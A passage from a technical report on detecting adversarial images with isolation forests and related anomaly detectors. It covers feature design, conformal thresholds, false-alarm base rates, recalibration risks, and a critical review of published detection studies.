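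They changed the tree to deal with this. Once a group holds no more than a tenth of the tree's subsample, the tree stops dividing it and places split values outside the group's range, which creates empty leaves for values missing from the subsample. They compared the two forests on 14 public datasets, after removing all anomalies from the training portions, and theirs did better on most of them. AUC rose from 0.789 to 0.931 on a handwritten digit dataset and from 0.851 to 0.977 on a forest cover dataset. On a breast cancer dataset it fell from 0.995 to 0.953, apparently because the training data included a few normal cases with extreme values, which suited the original algorithm. None of these tests involved adversarial images, but the original forest's weakness comes from where its splits fall, so it should also affect the detection of adversarial images.

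A feature that never varies in the clean images is an extreme case of the same problem. Step 2 skips it, so the forest never uses it. If the feature were a border pixel that is zero in every clean MNIST digit, the forest would fail to detect the signal that Carlini and Wagner traced to those borders.

### Uninformative features

Each split uses a randomly chosen feature, so including features that an attack doesn't affect leaves fewer splits for those it does. If the attack affects one of 51 features, a path of eight splits uses that feature with probability $1 - (50/51)^8$, or about 15%. If it affects one of five, the probability is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%.

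The effect on the score is easy to estimate for 256 clean images with independent, evenly spread features. Suppose that an attacked image lies beyond the clean range on one feature and is ordinary on all the others, and that the trees have no depth limit. An ordinary clean image has an average path of 10.2 and a score of 0.50. The attacked image gets the following:

| Features in the vector | Chance that eight splits use the informative one | Average path | Score |
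|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 83% | 9.0 | 0.54 |
| 18 | 37% | 9.9 | 0.51 |
| 51 | 15% | 10.1 | 0.505 |

With 18 features, the number in the natural-scene method, most of the signal is gone. With 51, the rise is only 0.005, which is probably less than the variation among clean images. This matters less if the attack changes several features. If it changes five of the 51, a path of eight splits uses at least one of them 56% of the time.

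Liu, Ting and Zhou state in their abstract that the forest works well in high-dimensional problems with many irrelevant attributes. That may well be true of anomalies that differ from normal points in many ways, but it is less reassuring for faint perturbations. Sternby and colleagues warn that when a point differs distinctly in a few features, arbitrary variation in the others can hide the difference.

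### Broken relations between features

The forest splits on one feature at a time, but an attack may leave every feature within its normal range and change only how two of them relate. In the toy row of pixels, for example, if the average squared difference between neighbours is scaled to 1.00 for the smooth clean row, the average for pixels two places apart is 1.95. On the same scale, the two averages are 1.60 and 3.07 for the more textured clean row, and 1.31 and 2.26 for an attacked copy of the smooth row.

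Both of the attacked row's values lie well between those of the two clean rows. Their combination is unusual, because a clean row with a neighbour value of 1.31 would have a second value of about 2.53. A tree can detect this only after several splits have narrowed the group to rows with a neighbour value near 1.31, and by then the path is already long.

*Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) mapped the scores of such forests in two dimensions. A forest fitted to two round clusters centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0) also gave low anomaly scores to "ghost" clusters, the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10) where each coordinate is normal on its own. When the data followed a wave, the forest treated the whole area as one rectangular block, so a point between two crests scored as normal.

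The simplest remedy is to add the ratio of the two squared differences as a feature. This ratio is clearly lower in the attacked row than in either clean row, so a single split on it can separate the attacked row.

This is also why rescaling a feature makes no difference but combining features does. Converting brightness from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-255 scale multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, so the split probabilities stay the same. Taking the ratio of two features puts the images in a new order, which rescaling the features separately can't do. Taking a logarithm keeps the order but changes the gaps. In the five-photograph example, it would lower the chance of separating E with a first split on neighbour difference from 67% to 56%.

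### Choosing the settings

**Number of trees.** MathWorks' *Anomaly Detection with Isolation Forest*, the manual for a current implementation, gives 100 as the default and states that average path lengths usually settle well before that. More trees help detect faint attacks. With evenly spread features and no depth limit, an ordinary image's path length has a standard deviation of up to about 2.8 splits across trees. Averaging 100 trees leaves a random error of up to 0.28 splits, or about 0.009 in the score, which is larger than the 0.005 signal in the 51-feature example. Averaging 1,000 trees reduces the error to about 0.003.

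Zheng and colleagues also prove a bound on this error, but it is too loose to help choose the number of trees. For 256 points, guaranteeing an error below one split with 95% probability would take about 121,000 trees. In their experiments, the error fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 trees. Using 1,000 trees requires only about 8,000 comparisons per image, which is negligible compared with running a neural network.

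The usual subsample of 256 images per tree is a reasonable start. MathWorks notes that small subsamples help detect anomalies that lie close to normal points or form dense groups, but advises experimenting when data are scarce. In its example with measurements of 150 flowers, forests with 50 and 100 flowers per tree each flagged seven flowers, with only five in common. A builder can run a similar check on clean images alone by refitting with different subsample sizes and random seeds and counting how many images near the threshold cross it.

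Large subsamples have a drawback when all the training images are clean. A tree built from 256 images has a 92% chance of including at least one from the most extreme 1% on a given feature, compared with 47% for a tree built from 64. More of the large trees therefore have splits that place such images within the normal range.

A short feature vector is better than a long one, and the 36 orientation bins in FeatureLens would be the first features to remove. Near-duplicates also matter, because three versions of the same statistic get three times as many splits. Choosing features based on what is known about how perturbations change images makes more sense than keeping those with the highest kurtosis, a common remedy for high-dimensional data. The kurtosis rule assumes that anomalies produce heavy tails, but in clean training data those tails come from rare clean images, so the rule could favour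 the features that cause false alarms. It also makes sense to keep any attacks used for tuning separate from the test attacks.

Fitting one forest to images from very different sources can create gaps in which attacked images look normal. Suppose one camera produces neighbour differences of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and another produces 30, 31, 32 and 33. An attacked image from the first camera has a value of 21, eight levels from the nearest clean image. Zheng and colleagues' formula gives it an expected path of 2.99 splits, compared with 2.82 for the clean image at 10, so the forest gives the attacked image a more normal score. Zheng and colleagues also show that the gap needed to detect an isolated point in the middle of the data grows with the square root of the number of normal points.

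With a separate forest for the first camera, the attacked image has a path of 1.83, the same as the clean images at the two ends and shorter than the 2.5 of those in between. But the detector has to know which camera took the image, and an uploaded file's metadata is easy to falsify. With a forest for each class, the detector has to choose the forest by the target model's label, which the attack may have changed. That could help, since the detector would compare a cat image mislabeled as a truck with clean truck images. A forest for each class also needs a lot of data, since with 1,000 classes, a subsample of 256 images from each already takes 256,000 images.

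An isolation forest can be trained on a set that includes attacked images. If 1% of the training images are attacked, 92% of trees built from 256 images will include at least one. Such a tree can isolate the attacked image in an early leaf, where similar attacks can land later. Sternby and colleagues' argument implies that this could improve detection. But the forest would then be better at detecting the kinds of attack in its training set than other kinds, and too many similar attacks form a dense cluster that looks normal, an effect known as masking. A builder who collects training images from live traffic may include some attacks by accident. A few should do little harm, but anyone able to submit many images could create such a cluster on purpose. The "contamination" setting in common software only sets the threshold and doesn't change the trees.

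With only two features, as in the autoencoder detector from Liu and colleagues' *Nowhere to Hide*, a path of eight splits has a more than 99% chance of using any given feature at least once.

### Extended and deep isolation forests

Hariri and colleagues' extended isolation forest replaces the split on one feature with a cut in a random direction. For a feature vector $x$, the tree draws a random direction $w$ from a standard normal distribution and a random point $p$ within the range of the current group, and sends $x$ to one side if

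$$(x - p)\cdot w < 0$$

Angled cuts can separate points that break a relation between features, and they largely remove the ghost clusters. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time. They also tried rotating the data by a random angle before growing each ordinary tree. This helped too, but each tree kept its own rectangular bias, and it is unclear how best to rotate data with many features.

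Extended forests are sensitive to scale because each cut adds features together. A feature measured from 0 to 255 would dominate one measured from 0 to 1, so the builder has to standardise the features first.

The extended forest doesn't solve the problem of uninformative features either. Donhauzer (2026) points out in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* that in high dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to every feature's axis. Suppose an attacked image lies five standard deviations from the clean average on one feature and at the average on the rest. Along a typical random direction, it lies $5/\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, standard deviations from the average if there are five independent features, but only 0.7 if there are 51. Letting each cut combine just two or three features helps, and many implementations allow this.

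Donhauzer's version gives some features more weight by drawing directions from a normal distribution with unequal variances. Sensitivity to a feature is proportional to the square root of its variance, so lowering the variance from 1 to 0.25 halves the sensitivity. When there are many features, giving one of them a moderately larger weight may have little effect. The builder also has to choose the weights, and tuning them on known attacks means no longer relying only on clean images.

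*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) presents deep isolation forests as a solution to a limit of the standard and extended forests, which can only make straight cuts. According to Cao and colleagues, the method passes the data through several neural networks with random, untrained weights and grows ordinary isolation trees on the outputs. A straight cut in a network's output can be a curved boundary in the original features.

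For a dozen image statistics, an ordinary forest with a few well-chosen ratios is a sensible starting point, because its short paths show which features made an image look unusual. An extended forest is better when there are few features and they are probably related in ways the builder can't specify. A deep forest is worth trying when those relations are likely to be curved, or when the input is a long vector such as a whole Fourier spectrum, but its scores are much harder to explain and its random networks may lose a faint signal.

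### Distance and boundary methods

The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an image's feature vector with the density around its nearest neighbours. It can therefore flag an image that falls between the clusters of two cameras' images or just off a narrow relation between features, and its score keeps rising as an image moves further from the clean data. It is a better choice than an isolation forest when the features are few and well scaled and the clean images form groups of different density. But it has to search stored clean vectors for every new image, and it works less well when there are many features. If an image is five standard deviations out on one feature, its typical distance from clean images is 84% greater than normal with five independent features, but only 11% greater with 51.

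A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the clean data and flags what falls outside. It suits clean images that form one compact region, even if its edge is curved. With the usual Gaussian similarity function, its score far from the data levels off at the most anomalous value possible, whereas an isolation forest's levels off at the score of the most extreme clean images. Using a one-class support vector machine requires the builder to standardise the features and choose both the width of the similarity function and the share of clean images to leave outside the boundary. Poor choices can make the boundary far too tight or too loose.

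In *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*, Cortes recommends forests over both methods because they are faster to fit, insensitive to feature scale, and robust to outliers in the training data and to data with several clusters. He also writes that a one-class support vector machine can't match them on a standard set of satellite measurements, even with tuning. Cortes wrote the software he describes, and his example fits every model to data that include the anomalies. Robustness to anomalies matters much less when the training images are clean, so his comparison is weak evidence for this use.

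Two newer methods keep the idea of isolation but replace random splits with distances. Nearest-neighbour isolation, which Cao and colleagues describe, draws a sphere around each point in a subsample, extending to that point's nearest neighbour. A new image outside all the spheres gets the maximum score of 1 from that subsample, so an image beyond the clean range no longer gets the same score as a rare clean one.

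*RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) connects the training points by the shortest possible network of lines, a minimum spanning tree. It divides each line's length by the line's distance from the point being scored, and uses the sum of the results in place of the path length. With one feature, this gives exactly Zheng and colleagues' formula for the training points, but it treats new points differently. With the five neighbour differences from the photographs, RIFT's version for large datasets gives a new image at 31 a value of 2.27 and one at 120 a value of 1.17, where lower means more unusual. An isolation forest can't distinguish these two images. On standard benchmarks, RIFT was about as accurate as an isolation forest, and the version for large datasets varied much less between random seeds. Like the local outlier factor, RIFT depends on distances, so the builder has to put the features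 on comparable scales.

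## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

An isolation forest only ranks images from ordinary to unusual, so the operator has to choose the anomaly score that raises an alarm. The best way is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the matching threshold on calibration images, which are clean images not used to grow the trees.

Training images are a less reliable guide because each one influenced where the splits fell. On neighbour difference alone, photograph E, the grainy night scene from the five-photograph example, scores 0.69 in a forest grown with it but only 0.60 in a forest grown from the other four. A threshold based on its training score would be too high for similar new images. The effect is small in large training sets. With 10,000 images and 256 per tree, each image appears in fewer than 3% of the trees. But clean images are usually easy to get, so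 there is little reason not to hold some back. The builder shouldn't use the held-back images to choose features or settings either.

### The contamination setting

In scikit-learn's widely used *IsolationForest*, the "contamination" setting determines the threshold. The documentation defines it as the proportion of outliers in the data, so a value of 0.01 sets the threshold that flags 1% of the training images. When those images are all clean, the setting is a target false-positive rate, but one measured on the training images instead of new ones. A user who enters the share of attacks they expect in live traffic will get a false-positive rate of roughly that size, whether or not that rate is acceptable.

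The default value, "auto", flags every image with an anomaly score above 0.5. The false-positive rate then depends entirely on the data. In the earlier example of 256 evenly spaced values of a single feature, about a third of the clean images score above 0.5. But on data simulated by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, an apparently equivalent threshold gave a false-positive rate that was probably below 2.5%.

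Another approach sets the threshold on a separate batch with a known share of attacks. Seldon's *Isolation Forest outlier detection on KDD Cup ‘99 dataset*, a software tutorial on detecting network intrusions, uses a batch with 5% attacks and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The forest scored one type of attack too low for this threshold to catch, and Seldon notes that a good threshold is hard to infer without explicit knowledge of the outliers. The percentile must also match the share of attacks in the batch. If the batch contained no attacks, the same rule would flag 5% of clean images.

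### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value converts an anomaly score into a statement about clean images. For a new image with score $s$ and calibration images with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$,

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose seven of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image. Then $p = 8/1000$, or 0.8%. An operator who accepts a 1% false-positive rate flags the image, but one who accepts only 0.1% does not.

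A clean image has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of getting a p-value of $\alpha$ or less. If the new image is clean and resembles the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it lands in the top $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$. This guarantee holds even for a poor detector, because it limits only false alarms, not missed attacks. It requires exchangeability, which means that new clean images and calibration images could swap places without changing the probabilities. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that data collected over time often violate this assumption.

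With $n$ calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 images. With 998, the smallest p-value is 1/999, just above 0.1%, and the detector never raises an alarm. Isolation forest scores also level off beyond the range of the training images. If one of the 999 calibration images has the forest's maximum score, no attack can get a p-value below 2/1000, and the detector again never raises an alarm.

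It is better to have far more than 999 images, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, and the real false-positive rate varies from set to set. Bates and colleagues show that, if no scores are tied, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 999 images and a 0.1% target, the real rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. With 9,999 images, the chance of exceeding 0.2% falls to 0.5%.

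An operator who wants to be 90% sure that the true false alarm rate is at most 0.1% can score 2,302 clean calibration images and flag only new images that score higher than all of them. If more than 0.1% of clean images scored that high, the chance of seeing none of them in the calibration set would be less than $0.999^{2302}$, or just under 10%.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked and the detector catches 95% of attacks. A million images then include 1,000 attacks, of which it catches 950. At a 10% false-positive rate, it also flags 99,900 clean images, so only 0.9% of alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are attacked,

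$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. About half of the alarms are real when the false-positive rate is close to $\pi$ times the true-positive rate, here about 0.1%.

This calculation is too optimistic because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also makes the detector miss more attacks. The last two columns of the table show a detector with an AUC of 0.98. It catches 95% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate, and its scores for clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread.

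| False-positive rate | False alarms per million images | Real alarms if TPR stays at 95% | Share real | Real alarms at AUC 0.98 | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 950 | 0.9% | 950 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% | 726 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% | 435 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 950 | 90% | 214 | 68% |

Even a detector with an excellent AUC misses more than half of the attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and most of its alarms are still false.

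The argument was already familiar in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. If the detector caught 70% of those 20 records and wrongly flagged one normal record in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low false-positive rate, and expected that staff would learn to ignore all alarms if a high share were false.

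When images arrive in batches, an operator can limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged images is then clean. Hennhöfer and colleagues tried this with an isolation forest on space shuttle sensor data and a target of 20%. The forest found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. Rare attacks are harder to flag, because they require very small p-values. At the same target, flagging a single attack among 1,000 images requires a p-value of 0.0002 or less, and therefore at least 4,999 calibration images.

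### Harmless changes that raise alarms

Clean images can differ from the calibration set for many ordinary reasons. This table uses the toy row of pixels, where an 8/255 perturbation raises the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels by 31%.

| Change | Effect on the statistics | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Removes faint detail and may add edges between blocks of pixels | Save clean images again at several JPEG qualities |
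| Blur | A light blur (weights ¼, ½, ¼) lowers squared differences by 64% | Blur clean images by several amounts, and add real out-of-focus photographs |
| Resizing | Halving the size raises squared differences by 44%; doubling it by linear interpolation lowers them by 75% | Resize with the software that users' apps and browsers use |
| Night scenes | Independent noise of eight levels raises them by 31%; halving the contrast lowers them by 75% | Collect real night photographs |
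| Screenshots | Most neighbouring pixels are identical, while text adds a few very large differences | Collect screenshots from several devices |
| New camera | Changes noise, sharpening and compression together | Photograph the same scenes with the old and new cameras |

Smooth images may cause as many false alarms as noisy ones, since the forest also flags low values.

To measure how the detector treats each kind of image, the operator keeps the threshold fixed and counts how many of each kind it flags. An overall average can hide a high false-positive rate on one kind. If 2% of uploads are screenshots and the detector flags a fifth of them, screenshots alone add 0.4 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, four times a 0.1% target. Checking that target for one kind of image takes about 3,000 examples. If the detector flags none of them, the operator can be 95% confident that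 the rate for that kind is below 0.1%.

The simplest remedy is to add the images that cause false alarms to the training and calibration sets, but this makes attacks with similar statistics harder to detect. A separate threshold for screenshots avoids raising the threshold for photographs, but it needs at least 999 calibration images of its own, and an attacker may be able to make a photograph pass as a screenshot.

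### When to recalibrate or refit

Images also change after launch, as users buy new phones and apps adopt new compression settings. A daily count of alarms gives early warning of these changes. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 100,000 clean images a day should produce about 100 alarms, usually between 80 and 120. If the count jumps to 200, the p-values of all incoming images help distinguish attacks from a change in the clean images. When clean images still resemble the calibration set, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A few attacks only add some very small values, whereas a new compression setting tends to shift the whole distribution.

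Sometimes a new threshold is enough. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues can calibrate a fitted forest on new clean images without growing new trees. This restores the false-positive rate, but if the new images score higher, the higher threshold also lets more attacks through. In that case, it is better to refit the forest and compare the old and new versions on a fixed set of attacks.

New calibration images usually come from live traffic. If an operator keeps only those the detector didn't flag, each recalibration removes the most unusual clean images and lowers the threshold. After ten such recalibrations of the same forest, a 0.1% false-positive rate grows to about 1.1%.

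*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured a similar effect, using CIFAR-10 photographs as normal images and pictures from other collections as outliers. The target false-positive rate was 1%. When outliers made up 5% of the calibration set, the actual rate fell to 0.4% and the number of detections roughly halved. Deleting as many of the highest-scoring images as there were outliers pushed the false-positive rate to between 1.7% and 3.6%, depending on the amount of contamination. The best practical method was to label the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and delete only the real outliers, which kept the rate at 0.8% to 1.0%, but a person may not notice a faint adversarial perturbation.

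Bashari and colleagues also assume that no attacker chose the outliers. With 9,999 calibration images and a 0.1% target false alarm rate, an image raises an alarm only if at most nine calibration images score as high or higher. An attacker who plants just ten high-scoring images in the calibration set can therefore get through any later attack that scores no higher than any of the ten.

Excluding flagged images blocks this shortcut but not a gradual form of masking. The attacker can submit many images that score just below the threshold, then slightly more unusual ones after each refit. Comparing each new forest only with the previous one may miss this, because every step is small. The operator should keep the original clean images and test attacks for comparison, limit how many training images come from one account, and take as many as possible from trusted sources.

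### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the image. This stops the attack, but it also turns away honest users whose images trigger false alarms, and the attacker learns that the image failed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare. Automatic rejection therefore suits services where users can easily do without the model's answer.

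Asking for another image is gentler. It works well if a blurred shot caused the false alarm, but not if the user's camera did, since the next photograph will probably fail too. It also gives attackers more attempts. If the detector catches 95% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 40% chance of getting at least one of ten images through.

The system can instead clean a flagged image, for example by blurring or compressing it, and pass the result to the target model. Honest users may not notice, and any loss of accuracy affects only flagged images. But some perturbations survive cleaning, so this is weak protection when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

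A human reviewer can supply the correct label or judge whether the request is harmful, even if the perturbation is invisible, but review takes time. At 30 seconds per alarm, the million images in the base-rate example need about 16 hours of review at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 840 hours at 10%. Human review therefore makes most sense for a small number of alarms with serious consequences. For the rest, the system can clean the image or request another one.

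### Pooling several images

A detector that is weak on single images can be useful against an attacker who sends many. Suppose it flags 1% of clean images and only 20% of attacked ones, and the operator investigates any account with at least four alarms in 50 images. An account that sends only attacks has a 99.4% chance of triggering an investigation, compared with 0.16% for an honest account. This assumes false alarms are independent. If an honest user's grainy camera raises their false-positive rate to 10%, their chance of being investigated is 75%.

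Combining p-values can raise the false-alarm rate because they all depend on the same calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every new image looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues show this effect for Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With three times as many new images as calibration images, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. With batches of 50 new images and 9,999 calibration images, their formula gives a rate of almost exactly 5%.

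A more general approach compares the distribution of a whole batch with that of clean data. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that FeatureLens later used as a feature. For most attacks, the test succeeded in all 200 repetitions with 50 attacked inputs, but it failed against one attack on digits even with 500. The test can't identify which inputs are attacked, and it also reacts to harmless changes. On digits, the discrepancy was 0.11 for unaltered images, 0.60 for a strong FGSM attack, 1.02 for blur and 2.16 for subsampling. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated their approach with optimisation-based attacks.

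*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaced this measure with two others, both computed from the target model's internal features. One compares how widely the features spread in the batch and in a clean reference set. The other adds random noise to each image many times and compares how much the features change. To set the threshold, the test mixes the batch with the reference images and splits the mixture at random many times. It raises an alarm if the difference between the batch and the reference set exceeds 95% of the differences from the random splits, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate per batch.

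On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while the best earlier method detected 75%. Batches that mix clean and attacked images are harder to detect. With 50 images per batch, USAD detected 90% of batches in which 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% of batches in which 20% were.

Larger batches help only up to a point. At 8/255, with one image in ten attacked, the detection rate rose from 65% for batches of 50 to 96% for batches of 1,000. With one in 100 attacked, it was 6.7% even for batches of 1,000, barely above the false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues explain that detecting half the attacked share takes about four times the effective sample size, $nm/(n+m)$ for $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones. They used 100 reference images, so the effective sample size stayed below 100 however large the batch. If one image in 1,000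 is attacked, a batch test on general traffic is unlikely to detect it, and the operator should group images by account or source instead.

Harmless changes in the images can also raise the false alarm rate. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, USAD's two measures flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches instead of 5%. With thresholds raised so that only 1% of these batches caused alarms, detection of PGD at 4/255 stayed above 99.5%. This is a good reason to calibrate on the harmless changes an operator expects.

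Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who know the method. They modified PGD to fool the classifier and reduce USAD's test statistic at the same time. Detection fell from 100% to 82% for batches of 10, but was 99.8% for batches of 20. An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack lowered detection to 45% even with 50 images per batch. Its perturbations had an average $L_2$ size of 0.072, or about a third of a brightness level per value if pixels run from 0 to 1, so saving the images as ordinary files might erase many of them. The batches in these tests appear to have contained only attacked images. A real attacker could also mix in clean ones, which sharply reduced detection in the ordinary tests even without an adaptive attack.

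## Published tests of isolation-forest detectors

Few researchers have tested isolation forests on adversarial images, and no published test appears to combine pixel moments, Fourier magnitudes and gradient magnitudes. The two most relevant studies are *Nowhere to Hide*, which presents an autoencoder detector called AEAE, and a 2025 study of FGSM attacks on driving video. Both report high detection rates, but the counts they report imply false-positive rates of about 10% or more.

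### AEAE: reconstruction error and changed predictions

AEAE's two features are the mean squared reconstruction error and the change in the target model's output between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it. On CIFAR-10 Liu and colleagues measured this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$ for the image, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives for the copy. If there are two labels and the probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. If they move from 55% and 45% to 10% and 90%, it is 0.63. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the feature was 1 if the top label changed and 0 if it didn't.

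The isolation forest had 100 trees, fitted on the feature pairs of 400 clean images. The CIFAR-10 test used 100 clean images and about 90 to 96 successful attacks on them for each setting. The ImageNet test used 50 clean images.

The table shows results for the smallest FGSM, PGD and BIM budget in the main tests, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and for two attacks that minimize the change to the image. "Relative size" is the mean squared perturbation divided by the average reconstruction error of clean images, calculated from the perturbation lengths that Liu and colleagues report.

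| Attack | CIFAR-10: relative size | Caught | ImageNet: relative size | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19 | 100% | 7.3 | 100% |
| PGD | 9 | 100% | 3.8 | 98% |
| BIM | 6 | 100% | 2.5 | 64% |
| DeepFool | 0.03 | 83% | 0.004 | 61% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 0.02 | 79% | 0.005 | 84% |

Reconstruction error detects the first three attacks because their large perturbations raise it far above its normal range. The other feature, divergence, contributes little here. In Liu and colleagues' plot for PGD, divergence is small for both clean and attacked images, presumably because enough of the perturbation remains in the reconstructed copy for the model to make the same mistake.

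Carlini-Wagner perturbations, by contrast, are far too small to affect the reconstruction error, but they only just change the model's answer. Reconstructing the image removes enough of the perturbation to shift the prediction, often by a lot. Measuring this shift has an advantage over using statistics of the image alone, which have mostly failed on this attack, but it requires running the target model twice.

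The CIFAR-10 budgets were very large, since an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 already allows changes of more than 25 brightness levels. The detector caught every FGSM, BIM and PGD image at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The BIM results at 0.3 add nothing to those at 0.2, because the average maximum change was still 0.2. A separate comparison is more informative because it tested the same three attacks at smaller budgets, 8/255 and 16/255, with reported detection of 100%.

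The false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 10%, which is too high for most services where attacks are rare. This estimate comes from ten false alarms in only 100 clean test images, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 17%, at 95% confidence. The detector caught 76 of 96 Carlini-Wagner images, which gives a range of about 70% to 86% for the detection rate, so the differences between the four settings of $\kappa$ (79% to 85%) may be due to chance.

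The detector did much worse on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues give precision instead of a false-positive rate, but the number of false alarms can be calculated from it. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the detector caught all 50 FGSM images with a precision of 78.13%, so 14 of its 64 alarms were false, and it flagged 28% of the 50 clean images. The Carlini-Wagner results imply 23 false alarms, or 46% of the clean images. A single forest with a fixed threshold should flag the same clean images whatever the attack, so the clean images or the forest probably differed between these tests. At $\kappa = 1.5$ the detector caught 60% of attacks while flagging 46% of clean images, which is only slightly better than flagging images at random.

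Liu and colleagues also compare AEAE with six earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 and report that AEAE has the highest average detection rate. They give this average as 95.57% in one place and 95.70% in another, but the nine results behind it average 94.57%. A bigger problem is that the detectors had different false-positive rates. MagNet flagged only 0.77% of clean images, so its low detection rate is weak evidence of how it would do if it flagged 10%. The fairest comparison is with NIC, which monitors the target model's internal layers and had a false-positive rate of 10.08%. NIC caught 81.5% of attacks on average. Most of AEAE's lead over NIC comes from FGSM attacks, of which NIC caught 44% at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255.

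The isolation forest took 0.0003 of the 0.1974 seconds needed to check a CIFAR-10 image. The autoencoder and the target model took nearly all the rest, so using simple image statistics could make a detector like this much faster.

### FGSM in driving video

Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering*, aimed to protect the cameras of self-driving cars. They describe 10,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones, made by applying FGSM to each clean image at five budgets from 0.01 to 0.2. The target model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They report 98.2% precision, 97.5% recall (the true-positive rate) and 98.7% accuracy, with detection rising from 94.3% at the smallest budget to 99.8% at the largest.

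The reported accuracy of 98.7%, recall of 97.5% and precision of 98.2% are inconsistent with a collection of 60,000 images, 50,000 of them attacked. At that recall and precision, the detector would miss 1,250 attacked images and raise about 890 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 96.4%. An accuracy of 98.7% would require about 30% of the test images to be attacked, instead of 83%. The difference matters because the false-positive rate would be about 9% if 83% of the images were attacked, but 0.8% if 30% were.

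The paper also works through one 20-second video, with these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked frames | 77 | 0 |
| Clean frames | 13 | 109 |

Its formulas swap the two classes. They use the 109 clean frames that passed as true positives and the 77 detected attacks as true negatives. Putting the counts in the right places changes nearly every result:

| Measure | As published | Recalculated |
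|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 86% |
| True-positive rate | 89% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 11% |
| F1 score | 0.943 | 0.922 |

Accuracy is 93.5% either way. At ten frames per second, an 11% false-positive rate means about one false alarm per second of clean driving. The true rate is hard to estimate from a single video because consecutive frames are similar, so a scene that causes one false alarm may cause several.

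It is unclear what the forest measured. Abhulimhen and colleagues give a formula for comparing two images but no list of the forest's inputs:

$$d = \sum (x_1-\mu_1)^2 - \sum (x_2-\mu_2)^2$$

Each sum is the variance of an image's pixels times the number of pixels, so for images of equal size $d$ depends only on the difference in their variances. In the toy model, an FGSM attack at $\epsilon = 0.01$ raises the variance by only 0.16%. This rise is easy to detect if the second image is the clean original of the first, because nothing else differs, but without the original, ordinary variation between photographs hides it completely. A deployed detector usually receives only the attacked image, so results that depend on the original wouldn't apply to it.

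A video detector could compare each frame with the one before it. The counts add up to 199, which may reflect this method, since a 20-second video at ten frames per second has 200 frames and therefore 199 consecutive pairs. But movement also changes the variance from frame to frame. And if an attacker perturbs every frame, the variances of both frames in a pair rise by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changes.

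Image size is another possible confound. The attack program shrank frames to 224 by 224 pixels, and $d$ uses sums instead of averages. If the clean frames kept their original size, the detector could have separated them from the attacked frames by pixel count.

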